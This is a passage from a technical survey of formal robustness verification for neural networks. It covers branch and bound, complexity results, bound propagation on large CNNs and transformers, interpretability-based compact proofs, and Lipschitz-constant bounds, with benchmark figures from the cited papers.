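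A low-dimensional input space also limits how many sign patterns can occur. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat surface. A layer of 1,000 neurons divides a five-dimensional space into at most about 8 × 10^12 regions, far fewer than the 2^1000 (about 10^301) possible combinations of 1,000 signs. With 1,000 or more inputs, all of these combinations can occur.

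Image tasks usually have thousands of varying inputs and a small radius, so verifiers split neurons rather than inputs. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Neuron splitting also always finishes, because a linear program can decide each case once all signs are fixed. Input splitting may never finish if the worst-case margin is exactly zero, because some box will always contain the worst point.

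A first-layer neuron with weights w and value z₀ at the centre of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is unstable when |z₀| < ε‖w‖₁, so a larger radius makes more neurons unstable and raises k. Katz and colleagues measured how the radius affected Reluplex's running time on one ACAS Xu network. Around the slowest of five test points, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1, about a 2,400-fold increase in time for a tenfold increase in radius. Finding a counterexample can end the search early. Around another point, a proof at 0.025 took 609 seconds, but Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05 in 24 seconds.

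The number of inputs also affects k, although it does not appear in the formula 2^k. In a simple example, a first-layer neuron is connected to every input, has independent, normally distributed weights of mean zero and no constant term, and receives pixel values of typical size 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 3,072 inputs, about 27% of such neurons are unstable at a radius of 1/255, about 51% at 2/255, and about 99% at 8/255. With five inputs, only about 2% are unstable at 2/255. The share rises with the number of inputs because ‖w‖₁ grows as √d when the typical size of z₀ stays the same. Trained weights are not random, and a convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch, so these percentages illustrate the trend but do not predict k for a real classifier.

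### Hardness in the worst case

The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues concerns the search for a counterexample, that is, whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three terms. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

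1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clauses, and further neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

A weaker goal is to certify a radius guaranteed to be within some factor of the true one, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the classification. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The theorem applies to changes measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, and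 does not cover the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norms.

Neither result shows how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs, d. An algorithm might be exponential in d alone, taking time such as 2^d times a polynomial in the size of the network, and so be fast on large networks with few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. It considers whether a network with ℓ layers, ℓ − 1 of them hidden, outputs a positive number for some input anywhere in d-dimensional space. Listing all the regions on which the network is linear answers this question in time of about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the network's description.

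Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2. Under standard assumptions, this means that no algorithm can confine the exponential part of its running time to a factor that depends only on d. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that 3-SAT cannot be solved in subexponential time, implies that the exponent of n must grow at least in proportion to d, so listing the regions is essentially optimal. These lower bounds also apply to verification in general, because the positivity question is a special case of it. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard even when d = 1.

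These theorems all concern the hardest networks of a given size. Proving them requires only one family of hard networks, and the family in the 3-SAT proof encodes logical formulas in its weights. The theorems do not establish whether trained classifiers resemble such networks, and they do not rule out training networks that are easy to verify.

The early experiments were far from the worst case. In Katz and colleagues' tests of ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 neurons each, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged at most 69 for any one property. The longest single proof took 548,496 splits, far fewer than the worst case of 2^300. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' method certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values from Reluplex, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster.

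### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

That longest proof took Reluplex 180,288 seconds, or just over two days, on one network with five inputs and 300 neurons. Another property took 394,517 seconds in total on 41 networks and timed out on four more. The 2025 competition used the same ten properties in 186 tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that its version of α,β-CROWN proved 139 of these tasks in 151 seconds, an average of about one second each. Much of the improvement had come by the 2021 competition, where the verifier nnenum proved 139 tasks in 213 seconds. The tests ran on different hardware, so algorithms do not account for the whole gain. The ACAS Xu networks have stayed the same size, so their history does not show how verification time grows with the number of inputs.

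### Cutting planes, clipping and lookahead

Most recent work tries to reduce the number of cases by tightening the bound in each one or by choosing better splits.

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for every actual run of the network but excludes part of the relaxation. One example is the inequality y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5, which lowered the bound in the two-neuron example from 0.75 to 0.5. GCP-CROWN (2022) adds cutting planes to the linear bounds and can take them from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS (2024) derives them from the branch-and-bound search. Zhou and colleagues compared β-CROWN, BICCOS, and BICCOS combined with their own method, clipping. The table gives the percentage of tasks each proved, and the last column gives the highest percentage any verifier could reach. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for the two CIFAR-10 networks.

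| Network | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100, two networks | 59.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Cutting planes almost close the gap for the digit classifier but leave a 14-point gap for CNN-B-Adv. The TinyImageNet tasks vary 9,408 inputs, about three times as many as the CIFAR tasks. Even so, the best method comes closer to the upper limit on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100 or CNN-B-Adv. This shows that neuron splitting can work with thousands of inputs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding inputs, because the networks and their training also differ.

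Clipping addresses a weakness in how β-CROWN is normally used. Verifiers usually keep the limits on hidden neurons that they computed before the first split, because recomputing them for every case would take too long. In the example, if the first neuron is active, so x ≥ 0, and the second neuron keeps its old limits of −1.5 and 0.5, the lower bound on f is −1 without the β term and −0.5 with it. With the limits that hold for x ≥ 0, which are −0.5 and 0.5, the bound would be 0, the exact value.

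Zhou and colleagues obtain such limits by turning each split into a linear inequality on the input. In relaxed clipping, the verifier shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains every input satisfying the inequality, which here reduces [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. It then updates the neurons' limits from stored linear expressions. For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, they report that this update takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. Complete clipping gives tighter limits by bounding each selected neuron directly under the inequalities, but requires more computation.

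The method also helps with input splitting. A linear bound too low to prove the property on a whole box may still prove it on part of the box, which the verifier can then remove. Zhou and colleagues counted the cases on three sets of tasks that had few inputs or were otherwise suited to input splitting.

| Tasks | Cases without clipping | Cases with complete clipping | Total time, without and with |
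|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | 281 s, 169 s |
| Stability of controllers | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 s, 84 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 s, 2,846 s |

The number of cases fell by 79%, 96% and 52%. The time fell much less on the controllers and rose by 80% on the computer-systems networks, because each case took longer. Relaxed clipping was faster on those networks, taking 1,166 seconds when the verifier applied it after each split. Zhou and colleagues say the results without clipping come from the 2024 competition, so differences in hardware may also affect the times.

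The largest reduction, on the controllers, is a factor of 27. If each further level of splitting doubled the number of cases, this would allow fewer than five more levels. Even so, a reduction of this size can determine whether a proof finishes. One controller was for a drone that flies in a vertical plane and whose state consists of only six numbers. α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time on it after three days, while complete clipping finished in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion cases.

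The choice of split also affects the number of cases, as the badly placed cut at x = −0.5 showed. Verifiers usually choose a neuron by quickly estimating how much splitting it would help. Under its standard rule, α,β-CROWN shortlists neurons and tries one split on each before choosing. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try two levels of splits, but only near the start of the search, where a poor choice affects the most cases. In Marabou, they give higher scores to splits that help in both cases. If a split settles *a* more neurons in one case and *b* more in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that settles five in each case scores 2.3, while one that settles nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8.

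Davis and colleagues report that lookahead increased the number of solved instances by up to 57%. That figure comes from a single set of 235 tasks, on which Marabou solved 47 with lookahead and 30 without it. With other values of the depth parameter, Marabou often solved only 36, a 20% improvement. On digit classifiers, the change ranged from three fewer solved tasks to eleven more. Lookahead also takes time to compute, which slowed an easy query from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, but it cut the time for a hard query from 538 seconds to 66.

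Adding lookahead to α,β-CROWN, which already tried one level of splits, raised the number of tasks solved across six groups of image classifiers from 617 to 619. On the tasks that needed branch and bound to complete a proof, the average speedup ranged from 15% to 24%.

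## Bound propagation on large networks and transformers

Branch and bound repeats bound propagation for every case it examines, so it can be used only on networks where the verifier has enough time and memory for at least one round. On large networks, memory often runs out first.

### Counting coefficients

A processor that can run a network can almost always compute its intervals too, since they take up only two numbers per neuron. Linear bounds need far more memory because the verifier computes one coefficient per varying input for every neuron it bounds. It also needs a backward pass for each hidden layer. According to the running times in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, DeepPoly is slower than interval analysis by a factor of roughly the number of layers times their width, or about 41,000 for ten layers of 4,096 neurons.

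The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 channels of 224 × 224 neurons, or 3.2 million in all, and its input has 150,528 values. A full table of coefficients, with one for each pair of neuron and input value, has 483 billion entries and takes up 1.9 terabytes at four bytes each, whereas the network's weights need only 0.55 GB. The largest graphics processor (GPU) that Ladner and colleagues offered to competition entrants has 24 GB of memory, about one-eightieth of what the table needs.

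Nearly all of these coefficients are zero, because each convolutional neuron takes input from a small patch. In the first layer the patch is 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so each neuron has at most 27 nonzero coefficients, and storing only those takes 0.35 GB. But the patches grow with depth.

| Convolutional layer of VGG-16 | Neurons | Inputs in each patch | Full table | Patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
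| 1st | 3,211,264 | 27 | 1.9 TB | 0.35 GB |
| 4th | 1,605,632 | 588 | 970 GB | 3.8 GB |
| 7th | 802,816 | 4,800 | 480 GB | 15 GB |
| 10th | 401,408 | 25,392 | 240 GB | 41 GB |
| 13th | 100,352 | 115,248 | 60 GB | 46 GB |

Many patches in the last two rows of the table extend past the edge of the photograph. Leaving out the missing pixels lowers the figures to about 33 and 28 GB, which is still more than the memory of the competition's processor. The table also counts only one of the two bounds, and only the coefficients that remain once the backward pass has reached the input. Earlier steps of the pass can take more memory. For example, each neuron in the second layer depends on 576 neurons in the first, and storing those coefficients takes 7.4 GB, compared with 0.96 GB at the input.

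A verifier can avoid the memory limit by bounding the neurons in batches and keeping only their limits, but it must repeat the backward pass for every batch. It can also skip neurons that are already stable under their interval limits. When a task lets only one pixel vary, the final table shrinks to three columns. The option that needs the least computation is to use intervals for all hidden layers and run a single backward pass for the margin, but the loose interval limits weaken the final bound.

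### Splitting the work across processors

Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two techniques from large-model training to split bound propagation across several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every weight matrix and the matching part of the coefficients, and the GPUs add up their partial results. In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores a complete set of coefficients but only a share of the weights. The GPUs assemble a layer's full weight matrix just before they need it and discard it afterwards. All the experiments used two GPUs.

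| Network | What the GPUs share | Peak memory on one GPU | Peak on each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | Weights and coefficients | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Four layers of 8,192 | Weights | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| Eight layers of 4,096 | Weights | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| Large CIFAR-100 residual network | Weights | 4.61 GB | 4.64 GB |

Tensor parallelism halves the memory but loosens the bounds of deeper networks. To avoid extra communication, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the hidden layers' bounds with interval bounds. On the shallowest digit classifier they tried, the output bounds matched those from a single GPU to within rounding error. With two more layers they differed by up to 5.6, and with four more by up to 792. The bounds remained sound, but loosening of that size would make almost any robustness proof fail. Dividing only the weights among GPUs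 leaves every calculation unchanged, so the bounds were identical to the single-GPU bounds to the last bit.

Sharing weights saves little memory when other data takes up most of it. During branch and bound on one small digit classifier, the optimised slopes of α-CROWN took about 1.5 GB and the weights 1.5 MB, because the verifier stores separate slopes for every case in the batch. With VGG-16, the coefficients likewise take up much more memory than the weights.

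For the three wide networks in the table, Vorobyov and Ilyushin report memory use but no proved property. The one with 262,144 neurons is also easier to bound than its size suggests, because it has only one output to trace back and a single hidden layer, for which interval limits are exact. They completed one proof, for the residual network, and it did not need the second GPU, since a single GPU proved the same property with slightly less memory.

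### Products of uncertain quantities

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, each represented by a vector. Each attention layer computes three new vectors for every token, called its query, key and value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score. Softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and token i's output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

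In a network of affine and ReLU layers, the verifier multiplies uncertain quantities only by fixed weights. In attention, both factors can be uncertain, first when queries are multiplied by keys and again when the attention weights are multiplied by the values. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) described the first verifier for transformers, which bounds each product from below and above by a plane.

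Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Neither x + 1 nor y + 1 can be negative, so (x + 1)(y + 1) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ −x − y − 1.

For general limits the same argument gives

l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

The gap between the product and its lower plane is (x − l_x)(y − l_y). Its maximum is the width of x's range times the width of y's, so doubling both ranges quadruples the maximum gap, whereas doubling a ReLU's limits only doubles its gap.

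How tight a bound a plane gives depends on what the network computes next. If it computes xy + x + y, the lower plane above gives a bound of −1, which is the true minimum, while intervals give −3. If it computes xy − x − y, the true minimum is still −1, but the same plane gives −5. A second plane, xy ≥ x + y − 1, which follows from (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 0, gives the exact minimum for xy − x − y but −5 for xy + x + y.

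Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both planes. If P and Q are the two lower planes, the larger of them is P + ReLU(Q − P). Replacing this ReLU by its lower line with slope α gives the single plane

(1 − α)P + αQ,

which is a sound bound for every α between 0 and 1. Their tool BuFFeT can then search for good slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does. A faster version sets α to 0 or 1, depending on whether the ReLU's input range extends further below zero or above it. With the formulas in the paper, however, that range always runs from minus to plus the product of the two widths. The rule then has no basis for a choice, which makes the faster version's results hard to interpret.

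### Softmax and layer normalisation

Shi and colleagues bound the softmax in steps. They bound each exponential between two lines, sum these bounds, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and treat the final division as another product. Each step loosens the bounds. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds on the softmax as a whole. Because products are hard to express in convex problems, it uses bound propagation for attention networks instead, with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron.

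In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) solve one part of the problem exactly. They find the smallest possible weighted average of some fixed numbers, given a range for each score. They prove that the minimum occurs when the tokens with the smallest numbers have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. For K tokens, the verifier therefore needs to check only K + 1 combinations instead of 2^K.

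For example, suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and each score can lie between −1 and 1. Giving a score of 1 to the first zero, one, two or all three tokens, and −1 to the rest, yields averages of 1, 0.32, 0.60 and 1, so the minimum is 0.32. Bounding each softmax weight separately gives a lower bound of only 0.19, because it doesn't require the weights to add up to one.

No sound method that uses only the separate score ranges can do better. A large gap still remains between the proved and true worst cases, because the scores depend on the same input and cannot all reach their worst values together. On randomly generated attention problems, the method certified 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32. At 32 tokens, the average proved margin was −0.47, while the smallest margin an attack found averaged about +0.07.

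Layer normalisation, which transformers usually apply around each attention layer, subtracts the average of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. If the verifier knows only that this deviation lies between 0.1 and 2, the factor 1/deviation can range from 0.5 to 10. Shi and colleagues removed the division from their models, as did Liu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues report tighter bounds and comparable accuracy, but a certificate for the modified network does not apply to one with ordinary normalisation.

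### Certified radii for text classifiers

Shi and colleagues tested transformers of up to three layers that judge whether a review is positive, using Yelp reviews and SST, a collection of labelled sentences. They let the vector of one word, a few hundred numbers, vary and averaged the certified ℓ2 radius over ten sentences of at most 32 words. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the closest single replacement word that would change the verdict.

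| Layers | Yelp, intervals | Yelp, linear bounds | Yelp, closest word | SST, linear bounds | SST, closest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The distance to the closest word hardly changes with depth, but the certified radius on Yelp falls by a factor of about seven from one layer to three. Some of this gap may reflect real vulnerability in the deeper networks, since a vector that matches no word could change the prediction at a shorter distance. With interval bounds, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each layer. When two words could vary, in Yelp sentences of at most 16 words, the linear bounds certified a radius of 0.290 for one layer and 0.035 for three.

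Attention also makes the backward pass expensive, because every token depends on every other token. For n tokens and m steps of computation, a full backward pass needs on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices. Shi and colleagues instead carry linear bounds forward through each attention layer, with coefficients only for the words that vary, and go backward through the rest of the network. This reduces the count to about m²n. On smaller models, verification time on Yelp fell from 141 to 24 seconds, while the average ℓ1 radius fell only from 3.737 to 3.729.

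*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier that replaced the planes with a form of zonotope suited to ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls. It certified radii that were on average 28 times larger than before. DeepT also certified long sentences against every combination of synonym substitutions, where checking each combination separately would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Robustness to synonyms is a more meaningful property than robustness within a ball around one word's vector, because that ball may contain no other word.

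Liu and colleagues tested transformers with up to six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers and vectors of 312. They again let one word vary, but in the ℓ1 norm. Compared with the method of Shi and colleagues, optimising the planes made little difference at one layer but increased the certified radius by up to 3.6 times at six layers and about 2.7 times for TinyBERT. Finding a radius for the six-layer SST model took 974 seconds on average instead of 11. The optimised planes did worse than the older method on only one of the 1,400 tasks, and the faster version of BuFFeT did worse in a few cases. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with DeepT.

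Current models would need far more memory than the 2020 models. Storing the forward coefficients of every attention score in the 2020 models, for 32 tokens, four heads and 256 varying numbers, takes about 4 MB per layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers. For a text of 1,000 tokens whose first token varies, the same calculation gives about 260 GB for each layer after the first, even though each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. Batches could reduce the memory, but the model has 32 layers, and in experiments so far, radii shrink well before that depth.

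### Vision transformers and branching

In image tasks, a perturbation usually changes every token at once. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended branch and bound to products, exponentials and other curved functions. Their method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN. A single split at zero makes a ReLU linear on each side, but a product stays nonlinear however often it is split. Halving the range of one factor only halves the largest gap between the product and its linear bounds. The best place to split also depends on the function and its input bounds, so GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. This took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer.

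The tests used CIFAR-10 transformers with one or two layers, trained on PGD attacks. All 3,072 colour values of each image could vary by up to 1/255. The tests excluded images that plain CROWN could certify and images on which PGD found a counterexample.

| Transformer | Tasks | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
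| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting raised the number of proofs from 22 to 242 out of 300. Splitting only the ordinary ReLU neurons in the layers between attention gave 235, so most of the gain came from those neurons. The networks are small (a very similar model from the competition has about 75,000 parameters), so the results do not show whether ReLU splits would be enough in larger transformers.

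Rezazadeh and Davoodi instead tightened the bound without splitting. They tested small attention networks that distinguish the digit 0 from the digit 1, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. Plain CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images when the network had 16 tokens and 46.5% when it had 49. The exact softmax step raised these shares to 77.8% and 92.5%. More tokens therefore do not necessarily lead to fewer certified images when the networks are trained separately. The number of classes mattered more. With all ten digits and 16 tokens, the method certified only 1.2% at the same radius.

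### Proofs that use a model's internal structure

A general verifier has no information about how a transformer solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues asked whether such information could shorten a proof. They proved a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than robustness within a ball around a particular input.

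The models were one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, the most direct proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the sequence makes the proof 64 times longer.

In the trained models, attention gives larger numbers higher scores, so most of the weight goes to the largest, and the rest of the model copies that number to the output. A shorter proof can group the sequences by their largest number, their last number and the largest of the others, and assume the worst about everything else. This leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, groups, a number that does not grow with the length of the sequence. The proof gives a somewhat looser bound because it must reject a whole group, including sequences that the model gets right, if any combination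 in it might fail.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the model gave tighter bounds. The shortest proofs don't compute the full tables of scores. They approximate the weight matrices by a few main directions and bound the remainder by its worst case. The remainder looks like random noise, whose parts mostly cancel when the model runs, but a worst-case bound must be calculated as if they all add up. Gross and colleagues identify these compounding errors as a main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models. Interval bounds become loose in wide networks for the same reason.

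Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later applied the idea to other small models, networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the 120 permutations of five objects. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they report a proof that takes about a third as long as checking every input and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks had not led to any useful bound, although researchers had considered them largely correct.

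## Lipschitz bounds

Bound propagation starts again for every input and every radius. A Lipschitz bound moves almost all of this work into one calculation per network. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If F is the function that computes a classifier's logits, and both changes are measured by Euclidean length, then

‖F(x) − F(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ for all x and x₀.

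The inequality also holds for any number larger than the constant, so a sound certificate needs only an upper bound on L.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose class y has the highest logit at x₀, with a margin m over the runner-up. An input change of length r moves the vector of logits by at most Lr. The lead of y over another class shrinks fastest when the logit of y falls by some amount a and the other logit rises by a. This move has length √2a and shrinks the lead by 2a, which is √2 times its length. A move of length Lr can therefore shrink the lead by at most √2Lr, and y stays ahead for every r below

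m/(√2 L).

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves the same test geometrically, from the distance between the logit vector and the nearest point where two classes tie. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a separate bound for each pair of classes. This bound is the product of the bound for all layers before the last and the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. If the two rows are similar, this bound gives a larger radius than the general formula.

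Once L is known, certifying an image takes one ordinary run of the network, a subtraction and a division. The number of inputs affects only the run. The method stores no table of coefficients, and its formula gives a radius directly, without a search over radii.

The certified radius depends only on the ratio m/L, so a large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary residual network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but its margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its L must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 100. A classifier built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Dividing the logits by L would give any network a constant of 1, but it would shrink the margin by the same factor, leaving the radius unchanged.

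Certifying each image takes little computation, but L is a worst case over the whole input space, including inputs that look nothing like photographs. One very sensitive region therefore reduces the certified radius everywhere.

### Why the product of layer norms is loose

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*. The simplest upper bound treats each layer separately. A weight matrix W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of its spectral norm ‖W‖ (its largest singular value), and a ReLU never moves two values further apart, so the product of all the spectral norms is an upper bound on L. This bound is quick to compute even for very large networks, but the usual algorithm approaches each norm from below, so its estimate can be too small and make a certificate unsound.

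The product is the worst case, in which every layer stretches most the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every non-negative input unchanged. With ReLUs after both layers, L is 1. With five such pairs in a row, L is still 1, but the product is 1,024.

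The random ReLU-free network from the discussion of intervals shows the same effect in less contrived matrices. For wide layers, random matrix theory gives these values:

| Layers | Product of norms | True constant | Too loose by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 50 | 10^15 | 11.7 | 10^14 |

Unlike in the interval calculation, width does not affect the excess here, because a wide random matrix has a norm of about 2 whatever its size. The excess comes only from depth, and at 50 layers it makes any certificate useless.

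### Semidefinite estimates

A ReLU has a property that the product of norms ignores. If its input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δy between 0 and Δz, so

Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

The product-of-norms bound uses only the weaker fact that Δy is no larger than Δz in size. As Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, the bound therefore holds for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including ones whose output falls as their input rises.

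LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight, adds the results, and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable bound on L. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron.

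For the two-neuron example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5), the slope is always 0, 1 or −1, so L = 1. The two weight matrices have norms √2 and √5, and multiplying these gives a bound of 3.16. LipSDP gives a bound of 2. Its inequalities do not rule out the second neuron being active while the first is inactive, so it has to allow for the slope of −2 that this would produce.

LipSDP can never give a bound smaller than the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, because its inequalities also hold for the same network without ReLUs, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly that norm. On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP's bound was close to this norm, and so close to the smallest it could give. They conclude that LipSDP is nearly exact because they treat the norm as a lower bound on L, but the norm can be larger than L. For example, the function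 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, while its weight matrices multiply to 2.

The semidefinite program soon becomes too large. With one weight per neuron, solving it for a network with a single hidden layer took 5 seconds for 500 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 and 735 seconds for 3,000. Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 thus multiplied the time by nine. If time kept growing as the cube of the width, the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer of VGG-16 would take nearly 30,000 years. Using one weight per layer still took 473 seconds for 3,000 neurons, and it loosens the bound in the two-neuron example from 2 to 2.08.

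Depth is easier to handle, because the method can bound short groups of layers separately and multiply the bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues processed 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes by dividing them into groups of five. But multiplying the bounds brings back some of the compounding overestimation. In the random 50-layer network above, the exact constants for ten groups of five layers multiply to about 740,000, while the whole network's true constant is 11.7.

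Later methods make the semidefinite program smaller or avoid it. Xue and colleagues split its large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most in deep networks. *ECLipsE* (2024) works through the network layer by layer, solving a semidefinite program the size of one weight matrix at each step. Its faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each program with a formula and needs about one norm calculation per layer. In the two-neuron example, the formula gives a bound of 2.35.

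Syed and Hu show that ECLipsE-Fast fixes a free constant at 1 in every layer, although any value between 0 and 2 gives a sound bound. Setting it to about 1.5 in the example lowers the bound from 2.35 to 2.08, the same value that LipSDP gives with one weight per layer. They also say that methods based on LipSDP generally still scale much worse than the product of norms.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant within a chosen region, where each neuron's slope may have a narrower range. This local bound can be much smaller than a global one, but the verifier has to recompute it for each region and so loses some of the savings in computation.

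### Networks built to have L = 1

A better estimate of L cannot help much if the true constant is large. The alternative is to choose layers for which the product of norms is small and accurate. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. All its singular values are 1, so successive orthogonal layers cannot differ in which directions they stretch most. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product of norms is exact for the linear part of the network at any depth.

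Plain ReLUs work poorly in such a network. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but writing it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two weight matrices of norm √2, so the product of norms is 2. Many designs instead use activations that preserve length, such as the absolute value or a function that sorts values within small groups. The certificate can still underestimate the distance to the decision boundary, and equals it only if the margin falls at the fastest permitted rate all the way to the boundary.

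Ordinary training steps do not keep a matrix orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe an early remedy that adds a penalty to the training loss, but this leaves the matrices only close to orthogonal. Many later designs train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute an orthogonal one from it, for example exp(θ − θᵀ). This guarantees orthogonality but adds computation to every training step. Convolutions add more computation because several designs must compute them with Fourier transforms.

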